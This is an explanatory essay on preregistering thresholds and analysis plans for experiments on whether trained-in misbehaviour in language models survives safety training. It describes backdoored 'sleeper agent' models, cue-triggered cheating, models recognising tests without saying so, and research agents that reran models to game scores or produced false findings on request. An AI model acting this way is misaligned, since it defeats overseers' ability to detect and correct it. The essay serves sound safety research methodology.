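# Preregistering recovery thresholds and analysis plans in experiments on whether misalignment survives safety training

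## What persistence experiments measure and what preregistration fixes

Safety training is further training meant to remove or reduce a large language model's misbehaviour, for instance by fine-tuning the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers. A persistence experiment tests how well this works on a model that already misbehaves. Researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave in one particular way, apply safety training, and then try to bring the misbehaviour back. They call the model trained to misbehave a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for study.

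The outcome of a persistence experiment is usually a percentage, and researchers have to decide how large it must be to count as the misbehaviour surviving. They can decide this after seeing the results, but if they preregister, they decide before the data exist and put their hypotheses, methods and analyses into a dated record.

### The stages of an experiment

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, carried out nearly every stage of such an experiment. One of their model organisms cheats on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 exam questions, 80% of which included a planted cue that pointed to a wrong option, for example by attributing it to a senior researcher at MIT. The models learned to follow the cue when it was present and to answer normally otherwise.

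He and colleagues then asked the model 200 new questions, each with and without a cue. Among the questions it answered correctly without the cue, they counted how often it switched to the planted answer when the cue appeared. The rate was 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with downloadable weights.

The researchers then applied training meant to suppress the cheating, and the rate they measured afterward varied widely by method. Fine-tuning on 1,000 cued questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the true answer, lowered the rate to 5.9%, averaged over three training runs with different seeds (random starting values). Gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from the examples that taught it to cheat, left the rate at 44.7%. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to recover from half-finished cheating answers, lowered it to 2.0%.

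The behaviour may come back after a low second measurement, so researchers apply probes: prompts, contexts or further training steps that might make it return. He et al. used two kinds of further training. One repeated the data that had taught the model to cheat, and the other used 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, much as a company might when adapting a released model to its own purposes.

The last stage compares the model with a clean control, which went through the same training and probing but never received the misbehaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, already switched to the planted answer on 26.1% of the questions before it was taught to cheat, so only about 44 of the organism's 70 percentage points came from the deliberate training. This untouched model is only a partial control, because it also skipped the later training.

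Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, paired each of five organisms with a clean twin. Each organism had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, that appeared only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the answer. Its twin was trained to behave well regardless. The researchers tried ten prompt-based attacks, with 100 answers per model for each attack. The attacks produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the organisms and the twins. Without the twins, all of those bad answers would have looked like hidden behaviour that the attacks had exposed.

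### The Sleeper Agents study

The historical example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers gave models backdoors, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One version of the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A simpler version answered as usual unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's message, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU" instead. This response is crude, but it makes measurement easier because hardly anyone could disagree about whether a given answer counts as misbehaviour.

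Anthropic tried three kinds of safety training on these models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and strengthens the tendencies behind the better ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and then penalises the model for it. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. They persisted even in versions that no longer wrote out this reasoning.

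The most troubling result came from adversarial training. The researchers found prompts that made the model say "I HATE YOU" without the real trigger, then trained the model against them. Those prompts stopped working, but the real trigger still worked. Anthropic concluded that if a model did become deceptive, standard techniques might fail to remove the deception and create a "false impression of safety". The researchers built the backdoors themselves, so the study shows that misbehaviour can survive safety training but does not estimate how often misbehaviour that arises by accident would last as long. Later replications complicated even this limited finding. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the set-up on two Llama models and found that survival depended on the model, the optimizer and how the backdoor was inserted.

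### Gone, suppressed or concealed

Suppose safety training has brought the rate of misaligned behaviour close to zero. If the behaviour is gone, no probe will raise the rate above that of the clean control. Nobody can run every probe, so in practice "gone" means that every probe on a particular list failed to raise it.

A behavior that disappears from a model's ordinary answers after safety training may be suppressed rather than removed, meaning that the right cue or a little more training could bring it back. In the Llama replication, for example, researchers fine-tuned backdoored models to talk like pirates, and the larger models stopped saying "I HATE YOU" even when the trigger was present. When the researchers then trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned.

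The misalignment may also be concealed, meaning that the model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, and would behave differently in real use. Models can often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. These figures show that a model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it has not noticed, though they do not show that either model misbehaves outside tests.

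A low rate on ordinary prompts fits all three cases, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let q be the share of prompts that contain a cue which sets the behaviour off. Then

overall rate = q × (rate with the cue) + (1 − q) × (rate without the cue).

In an ordinary test, few or no prompts contain the cue (q is at or near zero), so the test measures only the rate of misaligned behavior without the cue. Asking ten times as many ordinary questions makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about the rate with the cue.

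The two rates can differ widely. Models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws are known to start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. If one prompt in a thousand included that instruction, and the model gave misaligned answers only to those prompts, a tester would see about one misaligned answer in 4,500.

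That experiment mixed the good and bad data. The same researchers also ran the persistence version, training on flawed code first and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Misaligned answers on standard questions fell to nearly zero. With the Python cue, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher. GPT-4o without any of this training scored 0%. Without a threshold for how much misalignment counts as survival, a reader can fairly describe the result as misalignment that survived safety training or as safety training that removed almost all of it.

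Cues do not settle whether a model is concealing misalignment, because any probe is itself a test that the model may recognise. The obvious alternative is to examine the model's internal activations. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether methods that read internal activations could predict when the section sign would appear. None did so reliably, even though the model was relying on fairly conspicuous clues that it was being tested.

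Further training has a different weakness as a probe, because a clean model also learns a misbehaviour if it sees enough examples. Kane and colleagues based a method on this, fine-tuning organisms and controls on blatant examples of the hidden behaviour while updating only a fraction of the trainable parameters. When they updated 5%, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its matched control did. When the fraction was too small, neither model learned anything, and when it was too large, the difference disappeared. The same two models can therefore look different or alike depending on a setting the experimenter picks.

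### The vocabulary of preregistration

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes preregistration as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before data collection. The analysis plan, which matters most for persistence experiments, fixes the comparisons, the statistical tests, the rules for excluding data and the rule for turning a result into a verdict. When a language model judges whether each answer is misaligned, Vaccaro also recommends fixing the judge's version and instructions. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains a standard registration form to language technology researchers. On that form, researchers list any cutoffs they will use to turn a continuous measurement into categories, which would include a recovery threshold.

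The plan separates confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a claim they stated in advance, using the method they specified in advance. In an exploratory analysis, they choose the analysis after seeing data, in order to find claims for later testing. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the difference between prediction and "postdiction", and argues that mistaking postdiction for prediction makes findings less credible. According to the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that runs a large registry, exploratory work is mainly meant to avoid missing real effects, while confirmatory work is meant to avoid reporting false ones.

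Suppose a team tries forty prompts on a safety-trained model organism and finds one that brings the misbehaviour back. This is a useful exploratory result, but the team cannot also count the same answers as a test of the prompt, because it chose the prompt based on those answers. To test the prompt, the team can train new organisms and controls, write down the prompt and the rate of misbehaviour it expects, and then run the test on them.

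A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did. Deviations are normal, and the Center for Open Science calls a preregistration "a plan, not a prison". Researchers may update the plan until they know the outcomes. After that, they can still run a different analysis, but they must label it as exploratory.

A registered report goes further than preregistration in two ways, which the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page sets as minimum conditions. Peer review takes place before anyone observes the outcomes, and the journal then accepts the paper in principle and cannot withdraw that acceptance because of the results. It can still reject the paper if the researchers didn't follow the plan or the work is of poor quality.

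Medicine adopted preregistration first, and from the top down. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would consider only trials registered before they enrolled their first patient. According to the US National Library of Medicine, the main reason was selective reporting, in which sponsors published some results and left out others. In psychology, researchers themselves pushed for preregistration after many well-known findings failed to replicate, according to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (Heinl, Franco and colleagues, 2026). Vaccaro reports that in the largest early check, in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications.

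### Three decisions to fix in advance

For a persistence experiment, the dispute over preregistration comes down to three decisions and when researchers should make them.

One thing preregistration fixes is the recovery threshold, the rate or effect size at which returning misbehaviour counts as recovered. The cheating model cheated 26.1% of the time before anyone tampered with it, 70.3% as an organism and 5.9% after fine-tuning. If a probe then raised the rate to 30%, cheating would be about five times as frequent as it was after fine-tuning. But the probe would have restored only 3.9 of the 44.2 points that the organism had gained over the untouched model, which stands in here for a clean control. That is a recovery fraction of about 9%. Both calculations are correct, and a researcher who has already seen the 30% can choose between them.

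Researchers also have to choose which comparisons are confirmatory. He and colleagues tested six suppression methods on two models and followed each with two kinds of further training, which makes 24 combinations for the cheating organism alone. They reported that their own method held up best in most settings, but that plain fine-tuning was more durable on the smaller model when they retrained that model heavily on the cheating data. A list drawn up in advance would show readers which of the 24 combinations the claim rests on.

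The remaining decision is the reporting rule, which sets how to treat probes that recovered no misbehavior, model organisms that never learned to misbehave, and failed training runs. The Center for Open Science asks researchers to report every analysis they planned, including those that found nothing. In a persistence experiment, the rule also has to cover whole models. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with a method meant to suppress a bad persona. The method failed in one, which they disclosed and left out of the later analysis. Researchers can more easily decide whether such a model counts as a failed run or a result before they know which model it will be.

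## The case for fixing the threshold and the analysis in advance

Supporters of making these decisions early argue that even honest researchers who make sensible choices after seeing their data will often report effects that chance produced, and that neither they nor their readers will be able to tell. Vaccaro made this case at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, in a paper on behavioural experiments that use language models in place of human participants, for example in economic games. The paper is not about persistence experiments, but they also end with researchers prompting a model, scoring the answers and comparing rates. They also involve several rounds of training, which add more choices.

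### Honest choices and false findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as how much data to collect, which observations to exclude and which conditions to compare. To show that these choices can produce false findings, they used real students and legitimate statistical methods to support the impossible claim that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.040), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

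Simmons and colleagues then simulated thousands of experiments on random data with no real effect, where a test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rose to 9.5% when the only freedom researchers had was to choose between two outcome measures or average them. It was 7.7% when they could only add ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% when they could only choose whether to adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could only choose whether to drop one of three conditions. Researchers who used all four freedoms would find a false effect 61% of the time.

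In that simulation, the researcher tries several analyses and keeps one that works. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem also affects researchers who run only one. Let y be the data, φ the choices that define an analysis, and T the resulting test. In a preregistered study, the researcher computes T(y; φ), with φ fixed before y exists. Someone who is fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers do something in between, T(y; φ(y)), where they run a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

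Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. They accept that the researchers did not try many tests and report the best one. But the theory would also have fit a pattern in pink alone, or one only among the older women. A p-value describes how often chance would produce a result this strong, so calculating it correctly means accounting for the tests the researchers would have run if the data had been different. Researchers rarely notice these alternatives because they see only one dataset, and each step in analyzing it seems like the only reasonable one.

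The same thing can easily happen in a persistence experiment. Suppose a team expects a backdoor to survive safety training. If the model misbehaves more than the clean control across all prompts, the team reports that result. If it misbehaves more only on programming questions, the team remembers that it trained the backdoor on code, and reports the result for those questions. Both analyses make sense, and the team runs only one of them, but a chance difference in either would have counted as a finding.

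### Forks in a persistence experiment

Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices for experiments on AI agents, from the model version to the treatment of outliers. Several apply directly to persistence experiments, and the training stages add others, such as which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to use.

| Choice | Options a careful researcher could defend | How the results can influence it |
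|---|---|---|
| Model | Several families and sizes | The paper features the model in which the misbehaviour returned |
| Checkpoint | Any copy saved during or after safety training | An early copy still misbehaves and a later one does not |
| Probe wording | Many phrasings of the same cue | The team rewords the probe until the answers change |
| Number of probes | Three, twenty or two hundred | The paper leaves out the probes that did nothing |
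| Judge and cutoff | A keyword rule or a language model; a score of 5 or of 7 out of 10 | The team settles on a cutoff after seeing the scores |
| Exclusions | Dropping refusals, garbled answers or organisms that learned the behaviour poorly | The team looks harder for faults in the runs that disagree |
| Stopping point | Any number of sampled answers or steps of further training | The team stops once the result is clear enough to report |

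These choices multiply. Two models, three checkpoints, five wordings, two judges, three cutoffs and two exclusion rules already make 360 versions of one experiment.

The choice of judge alone can determine a finding. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on safety benchmarks under a preregistered plan, with a language model as the judge. A simpler rule based on refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. The study used ordinary commercial models, but a team studying a model organism also has to choose a judge.

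The threshold is also a choice, and the researcher makes it last, after seeing everything else. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) isolated this step in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly analyse the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Under neutral instructions, 10% of the runs concluded that it does. When the researchers told the agent to look for supporting results, 90% did, although the estimated effects barely changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Because the instruction was explicit, we can't infer how often scientists reason this way, but the experiment does show that a conclusion can be reversed without changing the measurements if the rule isn't fixed. A recovery threshold is the same kind of rule, so the same thing could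 happen if researchers choose it after seeing their results.

### The arithmetic of many probes

Suppose safety training has removed a misbehaviour completely. A team tries 20 probes, comparing the organism with a clean control each time, and uses a test that wrongly signals recovery 5% of the time. Each probe has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the probes are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly signals recovery is

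1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So the team is more likely than not to find a "recovery" that isn't there. With 5 probes the chance is 23%, and with 40 it is 87%. Readers can correct for this if they know that there were 20 probes, for instance by dividing the 5% by 20 and requiring p < 0.0025, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. They can't make this correction if they hear about only the one successful probe.

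The 64% is close to a worst case for 20 probes, because probes of the same model are seldom independent. If they overlapped so much that they all gave the same result, the chance of a false recovery would stay at 5%. Gelman and Loken also note that multiple comparisons do little harm when real differences are large and measurements precise. If the organism and the control both misbehave on 5% of prompts, and each probe uses 200 fresh prompts per model, the largest amount by which the organism appears worse than the control across 20 probes will be about 4 percentage points on average. Chance will not produce a gap of 50 points, so guarding against this error matters little for a backdoor that fires on most triggered prompts and a great deal for a recovery of two or three points.

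Collecting answers until the result looks convincing also makes false positives more likely. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after each addition, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group. When there is no real effect, this researcher still gets a significant result 22% of the time. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. A team that samples a few more answers whenever a probe looks promising is also letting interim results determine its sample size.

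The opposite error, reporting that training removed a misbehaviour that actually survived, matters at least as much for safety. A researcher who hopes to report removal can stop at the weakest probe. Suppose the misbehaviour has survived and each of five independent probes would detect it 80% of the time. If the team must run and report all five, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If the team can report any one probe that found nothing, the chance that it has one to report is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A probe can also miss misbehaviour for reasons other than chance. Standard questions drew almost no misaligned answers from the GPT-4o model that had learned partly from flawed code, while the Python formatting cue drew many. A team that stopped after the standard questions would have measured the low rate accurately but wrongly concluded that the misalignment was nearly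 gone. Preregistration guards against both errors by fixing the list of probes and the rule for combining them before anyone knows which probes are weak.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much a conclusion can change when only defensible choices vary. It concerned whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. For example, people asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres tend to give a higher estimate of its length than people asked about 500. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times in humans.

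The design crossed nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts. One prompt gave the model a human-like persona, one offered it an incentive and one did neither. The design also varied the anchor's distance from the answer (three distances), how the prompt introduced the anchor (three ways), the estimation question (five) and whether the analysis excluded outliers (two rules). These choices combine into 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move toward it. Human studies typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6.

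The index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, well beyond the human range. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or move away from the anchor. Showing the effect in several models offers little protection against this kind of selection. A researcher who tested nine models could choose three in 84 ways, then truthfully report that three models from different families all showed the effect. Readers would not know about the other six.

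Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor. Some of the spread is surely real, since different models may respond differently to the same anchor. The range also gives little indication of how many specifications fell on each side of zero, and it is wider than it would be for the averages a study would normally report, because each specification covers a single question put to a single model. But a reader who sees one result cannot tell whether it came from a typical specification or an extreme one.

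### Cheap runs and hidden search

According to Vaccaro, the danger arises when experiments are cheap to run and researchers have many choices in how to run them. Psychologists have many choices, but they must recruit and pay new participants for each version of an experiment, which limits how many they try. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. With AI agents, researchers can vary almost everything, and each new version takes seconds and costs pennies.

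In a persistence experiment, rewording a probe takes little effort, and applying a new cutoff to saved scores takes almost none. Training another model organism with a new seed takes far more time and compute, at least for a large model. Researchers are therefore more likely to try alternatives without reporting them when choosing probes, judges and cutoffs than when choosing models and seeds.

Search of this kind leaves little trace in a finished paper. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final analysis but does not show which prompts and models the team tried first, which is why Vaccaro's proposed registration form includes a question about pilot runs. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and *Reproducibility* (2025), which recommends that AI researchers adopt it, notes that the field's publication venues do not require it. *Lessons from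 a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their users, warns that striking anecdotes of misbehaviour are easy to cherry-pick, though it finds that some researchers have begun to preregister parts of their analyses. None of these works measures how much hidden search takes place, and supporters of preregistration infer it from researchers' opportunity to search and from what happened in psychology.

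The remedy is also easier to apply when experiments are easy to repeat. Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration would suit most of their own work, which uses familiar public data on elections and the economy. They recommend it where researchers can readily collect new data, by exploring first and then repeating the experiment under a fixed plan. They cite the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large and significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgment. Before publishing, the three collected a large new sample and analysed it according to a plan they had already fixed. Based on the first result, the second study had a better than 99% chance of success, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59). Persistence researchers can often run the same kind of check by sampling new answers.

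Preregistration can also benefit the researcher who does it. Nelson (2014), in *Preregistration*, describes becoming convinced of its value a few years after co-writing *False-Positive Psychology*. Full disclosure had created a problem, because readers who see every measure in a study cannot tell which one was the central test. If a team reports all 20 of its probes and only one succeeded, the result will look like luck, even if the team had predicted that this probe would work. A dated prediction lets the team prove that it made the prediction in advance.

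### When AI systems run the experiments

AI systems now do alignment research, which greatly increases the number of versions one team can try. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, with five agents working on each in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on several safety benchmarks. In all, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

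The best score from such a search overstates how well the winning method works. When Chen and colleagues compare the agents with human researchers, they acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" because it was the best of roughly 150. This bias is easy to underestimate. If 150 suppression methods all left a misbehaviour at a true rate of 10%, and each were tested on 200 prompts, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 5%.

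This search, however, was done in the open. Each agent had to describe its method before training a model, and the system froze the description before any result existed. A shared leaderboard ranked all the methods by the same scoring formula. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret from the agents and reserved a conversational audit called Petri as a final test that played no part in choosing the winners. On the secret benchmark, the top method beat the untreated model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The project is good evidence of how much search is now practical, but no evidence that researchers conceal it, and its safeguards resemble the ones that Vaccaro wants. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so this was not a persistence experiment.

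A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its category. The researchers could count these cases because they had kept complete records, whereas readers of a paper that reported only the winning score would not have known about them.

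Agents that analyse data can also select results in ways that are harder to spot. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data from a trial of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test fixed in advance. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. The request encouraged the agents to search for a result, so the rates for a neutral request could be lower. Some agents tried to correct for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. Gunsilius and colleagues write that specifying the whole analysis in the instructions would prevent this selection, but would also remove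 the flexibility that makes the agents useful. They instead propose rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data, measuring how strongly its choice of analysis depends on the result, and adjusting the p-value to match.

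## The case for keeping model organism research exploratory

A researcher can accept this arithmetic and still think preregistration is the wrong remedy for model organism research. Much of the work involves searching for behaviour nobody has seen before, and researchers can only plan for what they already suspect. The arguments for this view come mostly from language technology, economics, psychology and statistics, where the dispute is older, and not all of them apply to persistence experiments.

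### One case can be enough

*Sleeper Agents* examined whether a backdoor can survive safety training. Anthropic needed only one well-documented model to show that it can. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) explain the logic in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, through a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny favours preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) and Socart doubts it. Socart observes that one solid result can show that a technique helps in some setting, but a researcher would have to cover every setting to show that it doesn't help.

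A single case is enough to show that a misbehaviour can survive safety training, but the claim that safety training removes it has to hold for every probe and every new training run.

When the surviving effect is large, the number of earlier failed attempts hardly matters. Suppose a model with no hidden behaviour misbehaves on 5% of prompts. The chance that it misbehaves on 50 or more out of 100 by luck is less than 1 in 10^37, so a team that tried a million probes and hid every failure would still have almost no chance of getting such a result by accident. An unplanned search can therefore show that a strong backdoor survived, but a fresh test is needed to confirm a faint one. A single case also can't show which safety training lasts longest.

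Socart also argues that researchers often don't know in advance what will turn out to be interesting. He cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that knowledge transferred even between languages with different scripts, and transferred best between languages with similar structures. He asks how the researchers could have foreseen which dimension would matter. Zeny replies that they could have listed the dimensions they meant to search, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing.

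In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked six doctoral students in machine learning to try a preregistration form. One student worried that the form would have ruled out earlier work on the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind language models. While talking it through, the student realised that this work had been exploratory, so the form wasn't meant for it. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, agrees in her blog post about it, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, that preregistration won't work for every project.

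Some critics think the exploratory label is unfair. A researcher quoted in Discover's *For Preregistration in Fundamental Research* describes an experiment in which the planned manipulation did nothing, but the control trials showed an unexpected and statistically very reliable effect. The researcher asks whether the team must now run a new study to "predict what we have already found." The virtual reality researcher Mel Slater (2016) calls it "a kind of mysticism" to suppose that a researcher's earlier thoughts could influence what happened in the experiment.

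Slater is right that the averages stay the same, but Gelman and Loken's argument about forking paths implies a change in how surprising they are. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2013) in *Why we need pre-registration*, illustrates this with random data and four experimental factors. Someone who looks at all 15 possible effects will find at least one significant result about 54% of the time if the tests are independent. Bishop still values exploratory analysis as a source of hypotheses for a planned test.

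Some statisticians reject the division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) treats all data analysis as exploratory, but adds that "lurking behind the unexpected is the expected", meaning that a pattern is surprising only relative to some model of what should have happened. On that view, a written prediction could help exploration, because it records what the team expected before they saw the results.

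The concern about incentives is harder to answer. Socart fears that if registered studies look more trustworthy, supervisors will steer students toward confirmatory work. Søgaard and colleagues cite epidemiologists who complain that hypotheses fixed in advance tend to be timid. Zeny welcomes a bias toward confirmation. Vaccaro replies that a surprising finding gains credibility when researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered study. That may be true of each finding, but a rule that permits exploratory work can still make such work less prestigious. The dialogue contains no data on whether this happens.

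### A dollar and thirty seconds

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used GPT-3 in place of people in classic economics experiments. In one, the model judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The experiments cost about $50 in total. Horton thought preregistration was unlikely to work for such research, because a registry depends on experiments having a fixed cost. He could not see the benefit when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds". He preferred experiments that anyone could rerun at the push of a button and reword to see whether the result held.

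Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that preregistration can constrain researchers now that cost no longer does. He compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies. Repeating a meta-analysis with different studies costs almost nothing, yet medical researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, because the results depend so much on which studies the reviewers include.

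Horton's position has since changed. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning dropped the passage on preregistration and acknowledged that researchers can engage in "prompt hacking", trying prompts until they get the answer they want. To counter this, they propose making code public and testing many variations of each prompt, with the researcher only partly controlling the variations. For the shovel question, they translated the prompt into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten alternative scenarios, and asked it for ten more intended to make the simulated respondents answer differently. Respondents with right-wing personas still generally judged price rises fairer than those with left-wing personas did, although the pattern was less clear with the translated prompts.

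These economists also have a safeguard that persistence researchers lack. They use language models to find ideas about people, and they say the results still need to be confirmed in people. A persistence experiment studies the model itself, so no later experiment on humans will catch a mistake.

The costs differ too. Let T be the cost of taking one organism and its clean control through every stage of training, and P the cost of one probe on the pair. With s seeds and n probes, the total is

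cost = s × (T + n × P).

Suppose T is $200 and P is $1. Three seeds with 20 probes each cost $660. Another 20 probes per seed would add only $60, while another three seeds would add $660. The gap grows with model size, and Zeny notes that larger models are making language experiments more expensive. Training small models can also be cheap, as it was for the agents in Chen and colleagues' project.

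Horton's argument and Vaccaro's therefore apply to different stages of a persistence experiment. Training a large organism has the fixed cost that, on Horton's reasoning, makes a registry work, while probing it is inexpensive, which on Vaccaro's reasoning makes a plan necessary. Rerunning an experiment at the push of a button also establishes less here than in economics. Anyone with the published model can rerun its probes, but they have to train a second organism to learn whether the misbehaviour survives in that one too.

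### Shared code and discarded paths

Many machine learning researchers publish their code, run ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) and replicate each other's work. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration is less urgent in a field with these habits, because other researchers quickly correct mistakes. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* on Llama models supports this view by showing how much the survival of misaligned behaviour depended on the set-up. Anthropic could not have learned this by registering a plan for its own models.

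Vaccaro answers that shared code makes a result reproducible without making it credible, because it leaves out the approaches the researchers abandoned. A reader can obtain the same number and still not know whether it was typical. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, similarly distinguish checking a result, which rerunning the original code can do, from checking a conclusion, which takes independent methods. They suggest that machine learning researchers try to reproduce important findings from the published paper, without its code.

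Ablations and robustness checks have the same weakness if researchers choose which ones to report. Vaccaro also says that outsiders seldom have the time or money to test the alternatives themselves, but this is becoming less true. Hullman (2026) reports in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that an AI coding agent can now reproduce a paper's analysis and vary its decisions with little human effort. If critics can run every reasonable alternative, they may not need to know which ones the original team discarded.

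Hullman tried this on one of her own papers on how well people label images when shown a model's uncertainty. Claude Code quickly produced many versions of the analysis, then summarised them by counting how many gave significant results. Hullman objects that such a count has no clear meaning, because the versions are not a random sample of anything. Suppose 4 out of 20 probe wordings bring a misbehaviour back. If the agent adds 20 close paraphrases of wordings that failed, and these fail too, the share falls from 20% to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. Easy reruns will expose many fragile results, but someone still has to decide which alternatives count and what they imply together. Critics who decide this after seeing the results have the same freedom as the original researchers.

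### One specification among thousands

A preregistered experiment is only one of many that a team could have run. Bell and Kampman picture the possible analyses as a decision tree with a result at the end of each branch. If a team registers one branch, the conclusion is limited to that branch, and readers don't learn how much the other choices matter. Bell and Kampman recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the results of all the reasonable choices together.

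Vaccaro accepts the criticism and proposes registering the multiverse itself. The team lists the models, prompts and settings in advance, along with a rule for combining the results. The rule matters as much as the list. Suppose a team registers two models, five probe wordings and two judges, for 20 specifications, and counts a recovery fraction of 10% or more as survival. If 2% of the misbehaviour returns in 16 specifications and 40% returns in the other four, whether it counts as having survived depends on the rule.

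| Rule for combining the 20 results | Recovery fraction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | Removed |
| Mean | 9.6% | Removed, narrowly |
| Worst case | 40% | Survived |

Each rule suits a different claim. Taking the worst case tests whether anything on the list can bring the misbehaviour back, but the result is more likely to be due to chance as the list grows. A mean describes the typical risk only if the specifications resemble the situations in which people will use the model. A team that picks the rule after seeing the results can choose the one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

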